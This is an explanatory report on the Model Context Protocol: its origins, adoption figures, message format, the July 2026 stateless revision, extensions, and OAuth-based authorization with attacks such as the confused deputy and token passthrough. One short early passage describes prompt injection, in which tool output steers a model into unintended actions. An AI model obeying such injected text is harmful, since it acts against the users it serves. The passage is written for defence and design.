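# The Model Context Protocol and similar standards, and who controls AI agents' access to the web

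## How AI agents reach websites, and why a common interface appeared

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it act. It takes a step, such as searching a site or filling in a form, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task. *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the American think tank New America, opens with the example of an agent helping someone renew a driver's licence. The agent might fill out the application, schedule the test and file for a fee waiver, instead of just explaining the process as a chatbot would. To do this, it needs access to the licensing office's systems, and probably to the user's calendar, bank and medical records too.

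The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the best-known common standard for this kind of access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024, and a fund under the Linux Foundation has held it since December 2025. Under MCP, a website or business publishes a set of functions, and any agent whose software supports the protocol can call them. Agents could reach websites before MCP existed, and they still use the older routes. The routes differ mostly in who decides what the agent can see and do.

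### Four ways to get something from a service

The simplest way for an agent to reach a website is to fetch a page. The agent's software requests a web address, receives the text and passes it to the model. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a web browser in March 2023, it restricted the browser to requests that retrieve information, which ruled out submitting forms, and sent its searches through Microsoft's Bing. It also set the browser to obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should not access, and published the network addresses the browser used. A website that agents reach this way can decide what to make public and what to keep behind a login, and it can block traffic that it recognises. Otherwise it relies on developers choosing to follow robots.txt, which is only a request.

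A browser agent reads the screen or the page's code, then clicks, types and submits forms as a person would. It can do almost everything a customer can do on the site, and if the customer has logged in, it can also use the account. The service never chose to offer this access to software. To keep agents out, it has to detect and block them or forbid them in its terms of use. The lawsuit Amazon v. Perplexity concerns whether a service may shut out an agent that its own customer has sent. The company behind the assistant, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, decides which sites the agent will open and when it must stop and ask the user. The method can also be slow. New America mentions an early agent that took an hour to order cupcakes, according to an OpenAI employee.

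A service can instead publish an application programming interface (API), a list of operations that other software may request, with the inputs each one needs. MCP sits on top of APIs and gives agents a uniform way to find out which functions exist and to call them. Each function is called a tool, and the program that offers the tools is called a server. Google's MCP server for Maps, an example New America gives, converts addresses to coordinates, looks up places and calculates travel times. The service first decides which tools to offer, so a shop can let agents look up an order but not cancel it. An assistant can use the tools only once it connects to the server, which depends on the assistant company and on the user or the user's employer.

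The last route is to hand the job to another agent. The user's agent states a goal, such as a refund or a hotel room under a certain price, and the service's agent works out the steps. Agent2Agent (A2A) is one protocol for this. According to New America, Walmart's chief technology officer has spoken of plans for agents that deal directly with customers' agents, exchange product preferences and recommendations with them, and automate the transaction. This approach lets a service keep much of its process private, because its agent decides how to handle the request and the user's agent may see only the outcome.

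The distinction between calling a tool and delegating a job is becoming less clear. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes servers that can run long jobs, ask for input along the way, and supply "skills", written guidance for multi-step work with the server's tools. Shopify uses skills to help Claude design and update a merchant's online store from end to end. A service that publishes skills has some influence over how the agent works, in addition to choosing which functions to offer it.

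### Two kinds of provider

Discussions of agents often refer to "providers", which can mean either of two parties with different interests. One is the service, such as a shop, bank, newspaper or public office, whose data and functions the agent is trying to use. The other is the assistant company, which runs the application people talk to. A claim that MCP gives providers more control may be true of only one of them.

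A common interface can increase or reduce a website's control over how agents use it. A shop that has been dealing with browser agents gains control when it publishes tools and agents switch to them, because the shop decides which tools to offer. But it loses some if most of its customers start to arrive through one or two assistants, whose makers decide which servers to feature and what the user has to approve. New America likens MCP to USB-C and adds that the protocol "concentrates control over how agents connect and operate". That is debatable for the protocol itself, since the specification is open and anyone may write software for either end of the connection, but it fits the assistant applications better because they have the users.

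### From plugins to a shared protocol

ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI announced together with its browser in March 2023, were an early version of the published interface. A service built or adapted an API and documented it in OpenAPI, an existing format for describing APIs. It also added a short file with a name and two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. Users chose which plugins to switch on. OpenAI inserted the descriptions into the model's input during a conversation so the model could call the API when a request seemed to need it. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Shopify, built the first plugins, and other developers joined a waiting list. OpenAI wrote that it expected open standards to emerge for such interfaces and described its own format as an early attempt at one.

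Three months later, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) offered the same basic mechanism to developers building their own applications. The developer describes a function to the model, such as one that takes a location and a temperature unit and returns the current weather. If a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model produces a structured message with the function's name and "Boston" filled in. The model cannot fetch the weather itself, so the developer's program runs the function and passes the result back, and the model writes the answer.

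That last step carries the risk of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text from an outside source as an instruction. OpenAI acknowledged the risk at the time, and a demonstration had already shown that a tool's output could steer a model into unintended actions. OpenAI advised developers to take information only from tools they trusted and to have the user confirm any action with real consequences, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

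Developers had built thousands of plugins, Gizmodo reported, but in November 2023 OpenAI removed them from ChatGPT's home screen as it turned to GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT with their own store. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that plugins lacked "product market fit". According to a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could not start new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024 or continue existing ones after 9 April. Services that had written plugins still had their APIs, but OpenAI's product decision had closed that route into ChatGPT.

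MCP began that summer, when the engineer David Soria Parra pitched an open protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers, a colleague at Anthropic. The two spent the next few months building it (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). Anthropic complained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) that every new data source needed its own custom connection. The company released ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. One of these was for Puppeteer, a program that operates a browser, so the routes to websites overlapped from the start. At first MCP worked mainly with servers on the user's own machine. The March 2025 specification added support for remote servers, which a service can run itself and open to anyone's agent, and this probably mattered more for websites than the original release.

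A shared protocol is appealing largely because it reduces the number of integrations developers have to build. If 5 assistants each need a separate connector to each of 40 services, developers have to build 5 × 40 = 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each service implements its own side once, for a total of 5 + 40 = 45 implementations. Adding a sixth assistant then takes one more implementation instead of 40 more connectors.

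The figure of 200 is a maximum, since in practice nobody builds every pair; popular services get connectors and small ones go without. The figure of 45 slightly understates the work, since it leaves out testing each combination and setting up users' accounts. Still, services describe the saving in much the same terms. Tom Moor, head of engineering at Linear, which makes project-management software, told Carey (2026), in *The next generation of MCP*, that his company built its server once and that it works with whatever AI client its users bring, without "hundreds of integrations". Five is also a low number of assistants if every application with a model inside counts as one. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* reported more than 1.1 million public code repositories that import a language-model toolkit.

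The saving also depends on rivals adopting the same standard. With one assistant, 40 services need 40 connectors without the protocol and 41 implementations with it, so a standard that only Claude supported would have saved no labour.

### Adoption, and what the figures count

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google said in April that it would follow. By December, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code all supported it, according to the Model Context Protocol blog (2025).

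The most frequently quoted figure is the number of downloads of software development kits (SDKs), the packages of ready-made code that programmers use to build MCP software. Soria Parra and Delimarsky, the protocol's lead maintainers, report more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with somewhat over 90 million in November 2025. They put the total since launch at 5 billion, including more than 4.5 billion in the past year.

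The number of SDK downloads differs from the number of users. An automated system that rebuilds a program may download the package again each time, so one busy team can account for thousands of downloads, while someone who reaches a remote server through ChatGPT downloads no SDK. The all-time totals are less reliable than the monthly figures because npm, the main registry for TypeScript packages, gives no all-time count. *All Repositories*, a dashboard of the MCP project's code, describes its total as a running sum to be treated as a trend.

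Announcements also cover different sets of kits. The figure of 97 million monthly downloads for December 2025 covered Python and TypeScript, IT Brief New Zealand reported. Some accounts still give that number for mid-2026. The November 2026 figure adds C#, Rust and Ruby. On 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement gave close to half a billion downloads a month for the project's main kits, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave 400 million. Downloads appear to have grown seven- or eightfold in a year, but the figures are too inconsistent for a much more precise estimate.

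Counts of servers vary even more. The project reported 10,000 active servers in December 2025. On 5 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* had 78,140 listings, nearly all from the official MCP registry, a public list where developers publish their servers. A listing doesn't prove that anyone uses the server. The tracker could measure package installs for only 24,806 of the listings, and ten listings account for about 65% of those installs. Claude's own directory had just over 950 servers in July 2026. Anthropic says that millions of people use them every day, which is the closest of these figures to a count of people, though it is imprecise.

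Tool calls are a closer measure of actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now holds the protocol, reports in *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) that ChatGPT users generated 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January. The post gives no number for January, so the growth could be from a very small base. OpenAI was also widening ChatGPT's support for MCP around that time, and one request can produce several calls. A request for help preparing for a meeting, for example, may involve a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive. Some services have published absolute numbers. Resend, which sends email for software companies, passed a million calls in a month, and Carey writes that a server for Cloudflare's own API has handled billions since February 2026.

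To judge who has control, it is more useful to know how much of a service's use comes through agents, and whose agents they are. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, said in July 2026 that agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. PostHog's *MCP leaderboard* breaks down traffic to the company's analytics server by the maker of the model. In a single week, Anthropic had 64.8%, OpenAI 32.1% and xAI 2.1%, based mostly on what the agents reported about themselves. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI thus accounted for nearly all the traffic, but some ran in other companies' applications, such as the code editor Cursor, which carried 10% of the traffic. Honeycomb and PostHog both sell to software developers, who took up agents early, so a newspaper or a shop is unlikely to see similar numbers yet.

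## What happens when an agent calls a tool through MCP

Every MCP tool call follows much the same sequence, whether it starts in ChatGPT, Claude or a code editor. Suppose a garden shop runs an MCP server, and a customer who has connected the server to an assistant types "Find me a hose for under £40 and put it in a basket". The messages in this example use the format of the current specification, which the MCP project published on 28 July 2026.

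### The host, the client and the server

The customer talks to the host, the application that runs the conversation and passes text to and from the model. The host creates a separate client for each server the customer connects, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server. The server belongs to the shop, which would normally run it remotely, like its website.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for permitting connections, enforcing consent and combining what different servers return. The host keeps the full conversation, and each server should receive only the context it needs. The garden shop's server should therefore see a search for hoses but nothing about the mortgage the customer discussed earlier. However, the server sees whatever the model writes into a call, so this separation depends partly on the model leaving out what the shop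 doesn't need.

### From the customer's sentence to a call

The client first requests the shop's list of tools with `tools/list`. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the inputs the tool accepts. The shop decides which tools to list. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list to vary with the permissions that come with the request, so a shop could offer order history only to people who have signed in.

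The host then puts the tool descriptions into the model's context, alongside the conversation. The protocol does not prescribe an interface, so the host decides how to present them. A host connected to several servers also has to handle duplicate names, because two shops' servers may each offer a tool called `search`.

The model decides whether the customer's sentence needs a tool, picks one and fills in the inputs, which is why the specification describes tools as "model-controlled". The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the host show the inputs before sending them, so that private information doesn't leak. It uses "SHOULD" for both recommendations and keeps "MUST" for requirements, so a host that lets the model call tools without asking anyone can still comply with the protocol.

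If the customer approves, or the host doesn't ask, the client sends the call. MCP messages use JSON-RPC, an existing format with which one program asks another to run a named operation:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_products",
    "arguments": { "query": "garden hose", "max_price": 40 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
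      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "ExampleAssistant", "version": "1.0" }
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| `jsonrpc` | The version of the JSON-RPC format, always 2.0 | Client |
| `id` | A label that the reply repeats, so that the client can match the two | Client |
| `method` | The operation, in this case running a tool | Client |
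| `params` | A container for the details of the operation | Client |
| `name` | The tool to run | Model |
| `arguments` | The inputs for the tool | Model, within the shop's schema |
| `_meta` | A container for information about the message itself | Client |
| `protocolVersion` | The version of MCP that the message follows | Client |
| `clientCapabilities` | The optional features that the client supports, such as passing a server's questions to the user | Client |
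| `clientInfo` | The name and version of the client software (optional) | Client |

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires servers to reject any call that lacks the protocol version or the capabilities. The sample call in the protocol's release announcement leaves both out of `_meta`, so a developer who copies it will get an error from any server that follows this rule.

The protocol does not verify the client's name, and the specification advises servers not to change their behaviour because of it or rely on it for security. A shop that wants to treat one assistant company differently from another therefore needs better evidence of who is calling, which the sign-in process can provide.

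The shop's server checks the inputs and the customer's permissions, searches the catalogue and sends back a result. The result usually contains text for the model and may also contain structured data, such as a list of hoses with prices. The shop decides what to return and in what order. The host passes the result to the model, which may call another tool or write the reply. The shop does not control the wording of that reply, and the assistant may mention only one of five hoses the shop returned.

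If a call fails because of its inputs, the server should return an explanation that the model can use. In the specification's example, a travel tool receives a departure date in the past, and the error message includes the current date so that the model can try again with a future date. The server reports errors in the request itself, such as a nonexistent tool name, in a different form because a model is less likely to be able to fix them.

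### Tools, resources and prompts

A server can also offer resources and prompts. A resource is a piece of data with its own address, such as a file or a database schema. The garden shop might publish its returns policy as one. The host decides how to use resources. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) suggests listing them for the user, providing a search or including them automatically. The server can give a resource a priority from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it is effectively required, but the host may ignore this.

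A prompt is a template for a request, such as a request for a watering plan with blanks for the garden's size and soil type. The user picks it, perhaps from a menu. The usual summary, found in a glossary by Zuplo, which sells API management software, is that the model invokes tools, the application selects resources and the user controls prompts.

These roles are the intended design, but hosts can depart from them. A host may let the model choose resources, or make the user press a button to run a tool. So a service that publishes its returns policy as a resource can't be sure any assistant will read it before answering a question about returns.

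### The same call before and after July 2026

Under the previous version of the specification, from November 2025, a client that called a remote server first had to open a session:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "initialize",
 "params": {"protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
            "capabilities": {"elicitation": {}},
            "clientInfo": {"name": "ExampleAssistant", "version": "1.0"}}}
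```

The server could reply with a session identifier, and the client confirmed that it was ready. Every later request then had to carry the identifier:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Session-Id: 7f3c-91ab

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_products",
            "arguments": {"query": "garden hose", "max_price": 40}}}
```

The July revision removed this opening exchange, known as a handshake, and the session with it. The client can now send the search as its first and only request. The body is the JSON message in the previous example, and these lines go in front of it:

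```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: search_products
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
```

Sessions made busy services harder to run. A large shop runs many copies of its server program, and a load balancer spreads requests among them. With sessions, a customer's second request had to reach the copy that had handled the first, or the copies needed a shared record of sessions. Carey writes that operators had to wait for sessions to finish or move them before updating a server, and that losing one copy could break the sessions on it. Google had the same problem on its cloud and co-founded the working group that redesigned this part of the protocol. Each request now carries its version and capabilities, so any copy can answer it.

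Cloudflare, where Carey works, and Google both sell hosting for MCP servers, and neither gives a figure for the savings. The reasoning is still sound. The change probably matters most to smaller services that already run an ordinary website and don't want special infrastructure for agents.

Clients and servers won't all upgrade at once, so a client may use a version that the server doesn't support. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) compatibility rules, the server then returns an error and the client tries again with a version they share. A client can also check which versions the server supports beforehand by calling `server/discover`. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires every server to support this method, but clients don't have to use it. The reply lists the supported versions and features. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) example, it also includes a sentence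 of instructions about what the server is for.

The new headers repeat the method and the tool name outside the message body. A gateway, a program that filters traffic on its way to a server, can act on them without reading the body. The garden shop could allow thousands of searches a minute but far fewer orders. An employer that sends its staff's MCP traffic through its own gateway could block a tool called `place_order`. Putting a harmless tool name in the header doesn't get around such a rule, because the server must reject a request whose header and body disagree. A service can also have other inputs, such as a region, copied into headers, but the specification warns against doing this with passwords or personal data, which every gateway on the route could then see.

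Tool lists now come with caching instructions. If the shop sets a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, the client can reuse the list for five minutes. The shop also marks the list as public or private, which determines whether a shared cache may serve the same copy to other customers. Clients can subscribe to change notices, but one that doesn't may use an outdated list until it expires. Servers should also list their tools in a fixed order, because assistant companies can save computation when the text they give the model begins the same way each time.

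### How a basket survives without a session

A shop still has to remember what is in a customer's basket. With no session to attach it to, the server gives the basket an identifier and returns it as part of an ordinary result. In the specification's example, the model calls `create_basket`, which needs no inputs, and receives this:

```json
{ "basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3" }
```

To add the hose, the model passes the identifier back as an input to another tool:

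```json
{
  "name": "add_item",
  "arguments": { "basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3", "sku": "hose-25m" }
}
```

The shop stores the basket's contents and decides how long to keep them. The model carries the basket's identifier from one call to the next. The specification suggests stating the lifetime in the tool's description, for example that baskets expire after 24 hours without activity, so that the model has this information when it creates one. If the basket has expired, the server should return an error that makes this clear, and the model can create another.

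The Model Context Protocol announcement of the May 2026 release candidate, a near-final version, argues that this method is often better than a hidden session because the model can reason about the identifier and use it across several tools, but it gives no measurements. One weakness is that the host may drop the identifier when it shortens a long conversation, leaving the model unable to specify the basket even though the shop still has it.

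In *MCP Is Growing Up*, Jones (2026) also likes the visibility but warns against a `basket_id` that works as "a magic token with unlimited power". If the customer has signed in, the server should check on every call that the basket belongs to that customer, so knowing the identifier isn't enough to open it. A shop that lets people buy without an account has no such check, so its identifiers need to be long, random and short-lived, because anyone who has one can use the basket.

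### When the server needs an answer from the user

Suppose the customer now asks the assistant to order the hose. The shop may want the customer to confirm the delivery address and the total before it takes payment. In MCP, such a question is called an elicitation. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that before July, the server could send the question as a separate request while the original call remained active. That meant keeping a connection open until the customer answered.

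Now the server ends the call with a result of type `input_required`. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the result contains the question and, if the server needs it, a string called `requestState` that records the job's progress. The client asks the customer the question, then repeats the original call with a new `id`, the answer and the unchanged string. Any copy of the server can finish the order because the second request contains everything it needs.

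The final specification writes the result type as `input_required`, and clients are to treat any value they don't recognise as invalid. Developers who work from older examples may use the wrong value, because the release-candidate announcement and Google's post both write it as `inputRequired`.

Supabase, a database company, plans to use the new method to confirm a project's cost before creating it and to check with the user before running a query that would delete data. Carey's examples include approving a software release and confirming a refund.

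The service decides what to ask and when, provided the client has declared that it supports elicitation. It can ask only while it is handling a request, so a shop can't interrupt a customer who is talking to the assistant about something else. The host decides how the question looks. The exchange doesn't prove to the shop that a person answered, since the specification allows the client to gather the information from "the user or other sources". A shop that needs firmer evidence of consent can use a type of elicitation that sends the customer to the shop's own web page to confirm.

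The `requestState` string passes through the client, so the server has to assume an attacker may have changed it. If the string affects access or how the order proceeds, the server must be able to detect tampering. The specification also recommends tying the string to the signed-in customer and the original request, and giving it a short time limit. These measures don't prevent someone from sending a valid string twice before it expires, so the shop has to make sure a gift voucher works only once.

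### Showing the shop's own page inside the assistant

With an ordinary tool, the shop supplies the facts and the assistant presents them. The user doesn't see the shop's layout, and sees its photographs only if the host shows them. MCP Apps returns some of the presentation to the shop by letting a tool open an interactive page, such as a form, a map or a product picker, within the conversation. It grew out of a community project called MCP-UI and OpenAI's software kit for apps. In January 2026 the Model Context Protocol project made it the first official extension, an optional addition to the core protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026), OpenAI had adopted it by April as the standard way for outside developers to build interactive features in ChatGPT.

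The shop writes the page in HTML and adds the page's address to the tool's description. The host can fetch the page in advance and check it for security problems. When the model calls the tool, the host typically displays the page in a sandboxed frame, a window that the browser seals off from the rest of the application. The garden shop could show its hoses with pictures and a control for choosing the length. If the customer clicks "add to basket", the page sends a request to the host, which can apply the same approval rules as it does to the model's calls.

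The shop controls what appears inside the frame, and the host controls almost everything around it. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a host can restrict which tools the page may call or stop it from opening links. The page can request access to the camera or microphone, and it can request that the host use another connected service, for example to add a delivery date to the customer's calendar. It can't read the host's cookies or stored data. The shop also can't make its page appear, as it could on its own website, because the model has to choose the tool first and the host has to support the extension.

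### Jobs that take longer than one request

Some jobs take too long for the assistant to wait for a reply. Google's examples include a database backup and a refund through a payment company, which it says can take between 10 and 60 seconds. The Tasks extension lets the server answer straight away with an identifier for the job and report the result later.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server alone decides whether a call becomes a task, but only if the client has declared support for tasks. The server also suggests how often the client should check on progress using `tasks/get`. The client should save the task's identifier so that it can resume after a crash. If the task needs something from the user, the server marks it as waiting and the client sends the answer with `tasks/update`.

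The client can send `tasks/cancel` to ask the server to stop a task. The server has to acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, so the task may still finish. An assistant therefore needs to check the task's final status before telling a customer "your order is cancelled".

Tasks were an experimental part of the core protocol from November 2025 until the July revision moved them into an extension. The revision also removed the method for listing all tasks, because without sessions a server could not safely determine which tasks to show each client.

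The Model Context Protocol maintainers expect to complete a draft extension for files before the end of 2026. Under the draft, when a tool needs a file, the client, rather than the model, fills in that input, and large files go straight to storage without passing through the model. The host must get the user's approval before sending anything. If no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the transfer can go ahead.

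### Features on the way out

The July revision deprecated several older features and two little-used settings for one of them. They all still work, and the maintainers have promised not to remove them for at least twelve months after deprecation, but new software should avoid them.

| Feature | What it does | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Tells a server which folders the host has made available | Tool inputs, resource addresses or the server's own settings |
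| Sampling | Lets a server use the host's model | A direct connection to a model provider |
| Logging | Sends a server's log messages through MCP | Ordinary error output, or the monitoring standard OpenTelemetry |
| HTTP+SSE | Connects clients to remote servers in an older way | Streamable HTTP, the current method |
| Dynamic Client Registration | Registers a client with a sign-in system automatically | A public document that describes the client |

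Sampling makes the most difference to who controls what. It would let the garden shop ask the customer's assistant to summarise a hundred reviews using the customer's existing model, and the host could refuse. Without sampling, a shop that needs a model has to arrange and pay for one itself, so the shop chooses the model and the host has no say in how it is used. Jones, a vice-president at the foundation that holds MCP, considers the deprecations sensible overall but acknowledges that deprecating sampling can make servers harder to move between environments and complicate work across several model providers.

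## What a service controls when it offers tools instead of pages

A hypothetical airline has a public website and a remote MCP server. The server offers two tools, `search_flights` and `book_flight`. Customers can also search and book on the website, which has a page of fare rules explaining what each type of ticket costs to change or cancel. The server has no tool for comparing those rules, and MCP doesn't require the airline to add one.

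The airline makes many such decisions when it sets up a server. It makes most of them for its website too, but there they usually affect software less.

| Decision | Public website | Remote MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Functions and data | Software can read whatever a page displays | Agents get the tools the airline lists and the fields it returns |
| Sign-in | The airline can put pages behind a login, which a customer's browser agent may be able to use | The airline can require an access token for the whole server or for some operations |
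| Which software connects | The airline can block automated traffic it recognises | The airline can accept only clients it trusts |
| Rate limits and price | Limits usually apply to a network address or an account, and reading is normally free | Limits and charges can apply to a user, a client or a single tool |
| Records | Pages opened and buttons clicked | Tools called, with their inputs, and the user and client if there was a sign-in |
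| Presentation | The airline designs the page | The airline supplies data, or a page in a frame if the host supports MCP Apps |
| Changes and withdrawal | Removing a page takes it away from people too | The airline can remove a tool or cancel a token and leave the website alone |

The server gives the airline much more control over what software can do and which software can do it, but somewhat less control over presentation. It also makes access easier to withdraw. The airline can stop agents from booking through the server by deleting a tool, while measures that keep software off the fare page will also inconvenience some human customers.

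The airline's records also change. They show that someone searched for flights to Lisbon on 12 May, but not that the customer spent ten minutes asking the assistant about cancellation. The airline may still be able to work out what agents looked for and couldn't find. Paul D'Ambra, an engineer whose company provides analytics for MCP servers, told the Model Context Protocol project that the July 2026 revision makes it easier to show services which tools their users would want but don't have.

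### What the missing tool costs the customer

Suppose a search returns two tickets to Lisbon, a Light fare at £89 and a Flex fare at £119. According to the website, a change costs £70 on the Light fare and nothing on the Flex fare. The `search_flights` result includes the fares' names and prices but not their rules, so an assistant looking for the cheapest ticket will suggest Light.

That may be the wrong ticket. If *p* is the probability that the customer changes the flight once, the Light fare costs 89 + 70*p* pounds on average, and the Flex fare always costs £119. Flex is cheaper on average when *p* is above 30/70, or about 43%. A customer with a 50% chance of changing the flight would pay an average of £124 with the Light fare. The tools don't return enough information for the assistant to calculate this. It could say so, guess from what the model learned in training, or look for the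 rules on the website. A browser agent could also open the fare page, unless the airline blocks it.

The airline might have left out the fare-rules tool because the rules are long and a model could misstate them, or because it earns a lot from change fees. An outsider can't tell the reason from the tool list, which shows only the functions that exist. The customer may not notice that anything is missing, whereas a website without fare rules would look odd to anyone who has booked a flight before.

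### How an agent gets permission to book

Authorization is optional in MCP. A server without it will answer anyone who can reach its address, which is fine if the server only provides a timetable but reckless if it handles bookings. Researchers scan the internet to count the servers that lack it. For remote servers that do use authorization, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends (with a "SHOULD") following a set of rules based on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for letting one program use a person's account with another without handing over the password. Many of the individual rules are requirements. Servers on the user's own machine get their credentials from the computer's settings instead.

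The sequence begins when the client tries to book a flight without a token. The airline's server refuses and tells the client where to look next:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.airline.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="bookings:write"
```

The address leads to a short document that identifies the airline's authorization server, the program that signs customers in and issues tokens. The airline may run this program itself or pay another company to do it. The client then fetches the server's description, which contains its sign-in addresses and an identifier called the issuer. The client records the issuer for a later check.

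Next, the client needs an identity of its own. An assistant company can arrange one with the airline in advance, but that doesn't scale when any assistant might meet any service. The method that Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* now prefers for strangers is a Client ID Metadata Document, a small public file whose web address serves as the client's identity. This one has the three fields that every such file must contain:

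```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"]
}
```

The last field lists the addresses to which the authorization server may send the customer back.

The client now opens the airline's sign-in page in the customer's browser. The request includes the scope, the MCP server the token is for, and a scrambled form of a secret the client has just generated. The customer signs in with the airline and sees a consent screen, which might read "Example Assistant wants to make bookings for you". If the customer agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code.

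The client must present the original secret to exchange this code for an access token, so someone who intercepted only the code couldn't use it. The client then repeats the booking call with the token attached, and must attach the token to every later request.

Before acting, the airline's server has to check that the authorization server issued the token for this MCP server, which is called the token's audience. A token for the airline's loyalty shop should fail here even if the same authorization server issued it. If the token is valid, the server still has to check that the booking belongs to the customer, as with the garden shop's basket.

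### What scopes can limit, and who sets them

The airline decides what its scopes mean. It could use `bookings:read` for viewing bookings, `bookings:write` for making them and `refunds:request` for getting money back. If an agent with only the first two asks for a refund, the server returns an insufficient-scope error that names the missing scope. The client can then ask the customer to approve a larger set. It should request the old scopes along with the new one to avoid losing permissions it already had.

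The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises services to start with a small set of low-risk scopes, or permissions, and ask for more when an agent needs them. A thief can do more with a stolen token that has broad scopes, and people may abandon a consent screen that lists too many. Asking separately for every small permission also irritates people, so the guidance suggests grouping scopes that people often need together.

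The client's default behaviour makes careful scope design more important. If the airline's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope on the airline's published list. The reason given in the guidance is that a general-purpose assistant doesn't know what the airline's scopes mean, and the customer can decide on the consent screen. Many customers will press "allow", so if the airline publishes all its scopes, an agent that only needs to look up a departure time could also get permission to request refunds.

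Employers may decide which MCP servers their staff can reach. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that lets an organisation set this through the system that already handles staff logins. Employees sign in once instead of approving each server. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta, which sells login systems, are adopting it, according to Model Context Protocol. An airline's corporate customer could use it to give only its travel department access to the airline's server, even if other employees would have approved the server themselves.

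### Choosing which assistants to accept

The airline's authorization server can also refuse a client before the customer sees a consent screen. Model Context Protocol tells developers that servers "maintain full control over their access policies". A service can admit only domains on its own list, accept any client with a secure web address, or check an unfamiliar domain's age before deciding. The airline could therefore accept ChatGPT and reject a price-comparison start-up without violating the protocol.

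Metadata documents make this kind of selection easier. Under the older method, Dynamic Client Registration, each installation of an application usually registered separately. According to Model Context Protocol, someone who used Claude Desktop on a Windows computer and then on a Mac created two registrations, and an administrator might see thousands of entries for one product. With a metadata document, an application can have one identity everywhere, so the airline can allow, limit or block it with a single rule.

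Selection works best with assistants that run on the web, where the company behind the assistant controls a domain, and less well with programs on the user's own machine. A malicious program there can point to a well-known assistant's metadata document and have the code sent to itself. The airline would see the genuine document and show the customer the genuine name. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* therefore requires the authorization server to display the return address's hostname, and recommends an extra warning if the only return addresses are on the user's machine. Most people probably won't understand a hostname like `localhost`. The protocol's maintainers have discussed signed statements from the assistant's own servers as a stronger defence, and eventually checks by the operating system.

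### When the wrong program gets the permission

The airline has less control when another company's server sits between it and the customer's assistant. Suppose a travel company offers an MCP server that books with many airlines through their APIs. The airline's authorization server may identify only the travel company as the client, whichever assistant the customer uses. If so, the airline's rule about which assistants to accept has no effect on these bookings.

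This arrangement can create a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. The risk exists when the travel company uses a single identity with the airline, lets assistants register automatically, and doesn't ask for consent separately for each assistant, and the airline keeps a record of a customer's earlier consent. An attacker can then register an assistant and get a customer to follow a link. Because the customer has already approved the travel company, the airline skips the consent screen, and the attacker gains access to the customer's account.

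The travel company is mainly responsible for preventing this attack. The Model Context Protocol requires it to keep a list of the clients each customer has approved, and to ask the customer to approve any new client before sending them on to the airline. Its consent page must name the client, the permissions and the address that will receive the tokens. The attack should become rarer over time now that Dynamic Client Registration has been deprecated, but servers that still support it remain vulnerable.

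MCP also forbids the travel company from taking a customer's token for the airline and passing it along, a practice known as token passthrough. A server may accept only tokens issued for itself. To call the airline's API, the travel company's server must obtain a second token as a client of the airline. With passthrough, clients could get around limits that depend on which service a token was issued for, and the airline's logs might attribute requests to the wrong party. A thief could also use one stolen token at several companies.

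The July 2026 revision added a check against another mistake, in which a client sends a code to the wrong authorization server. An assistant that connects to dozens of services deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker's server gets the client to send it a code that a legitimate server issued. The client's secret doesn't protect the code, because the client sends both to the attacker.

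An honest authorization server should put its identifier in the `iss` field of its reply. Before the client sends the code anywhere, it compares that identifier with the issuer it recorded at the start.

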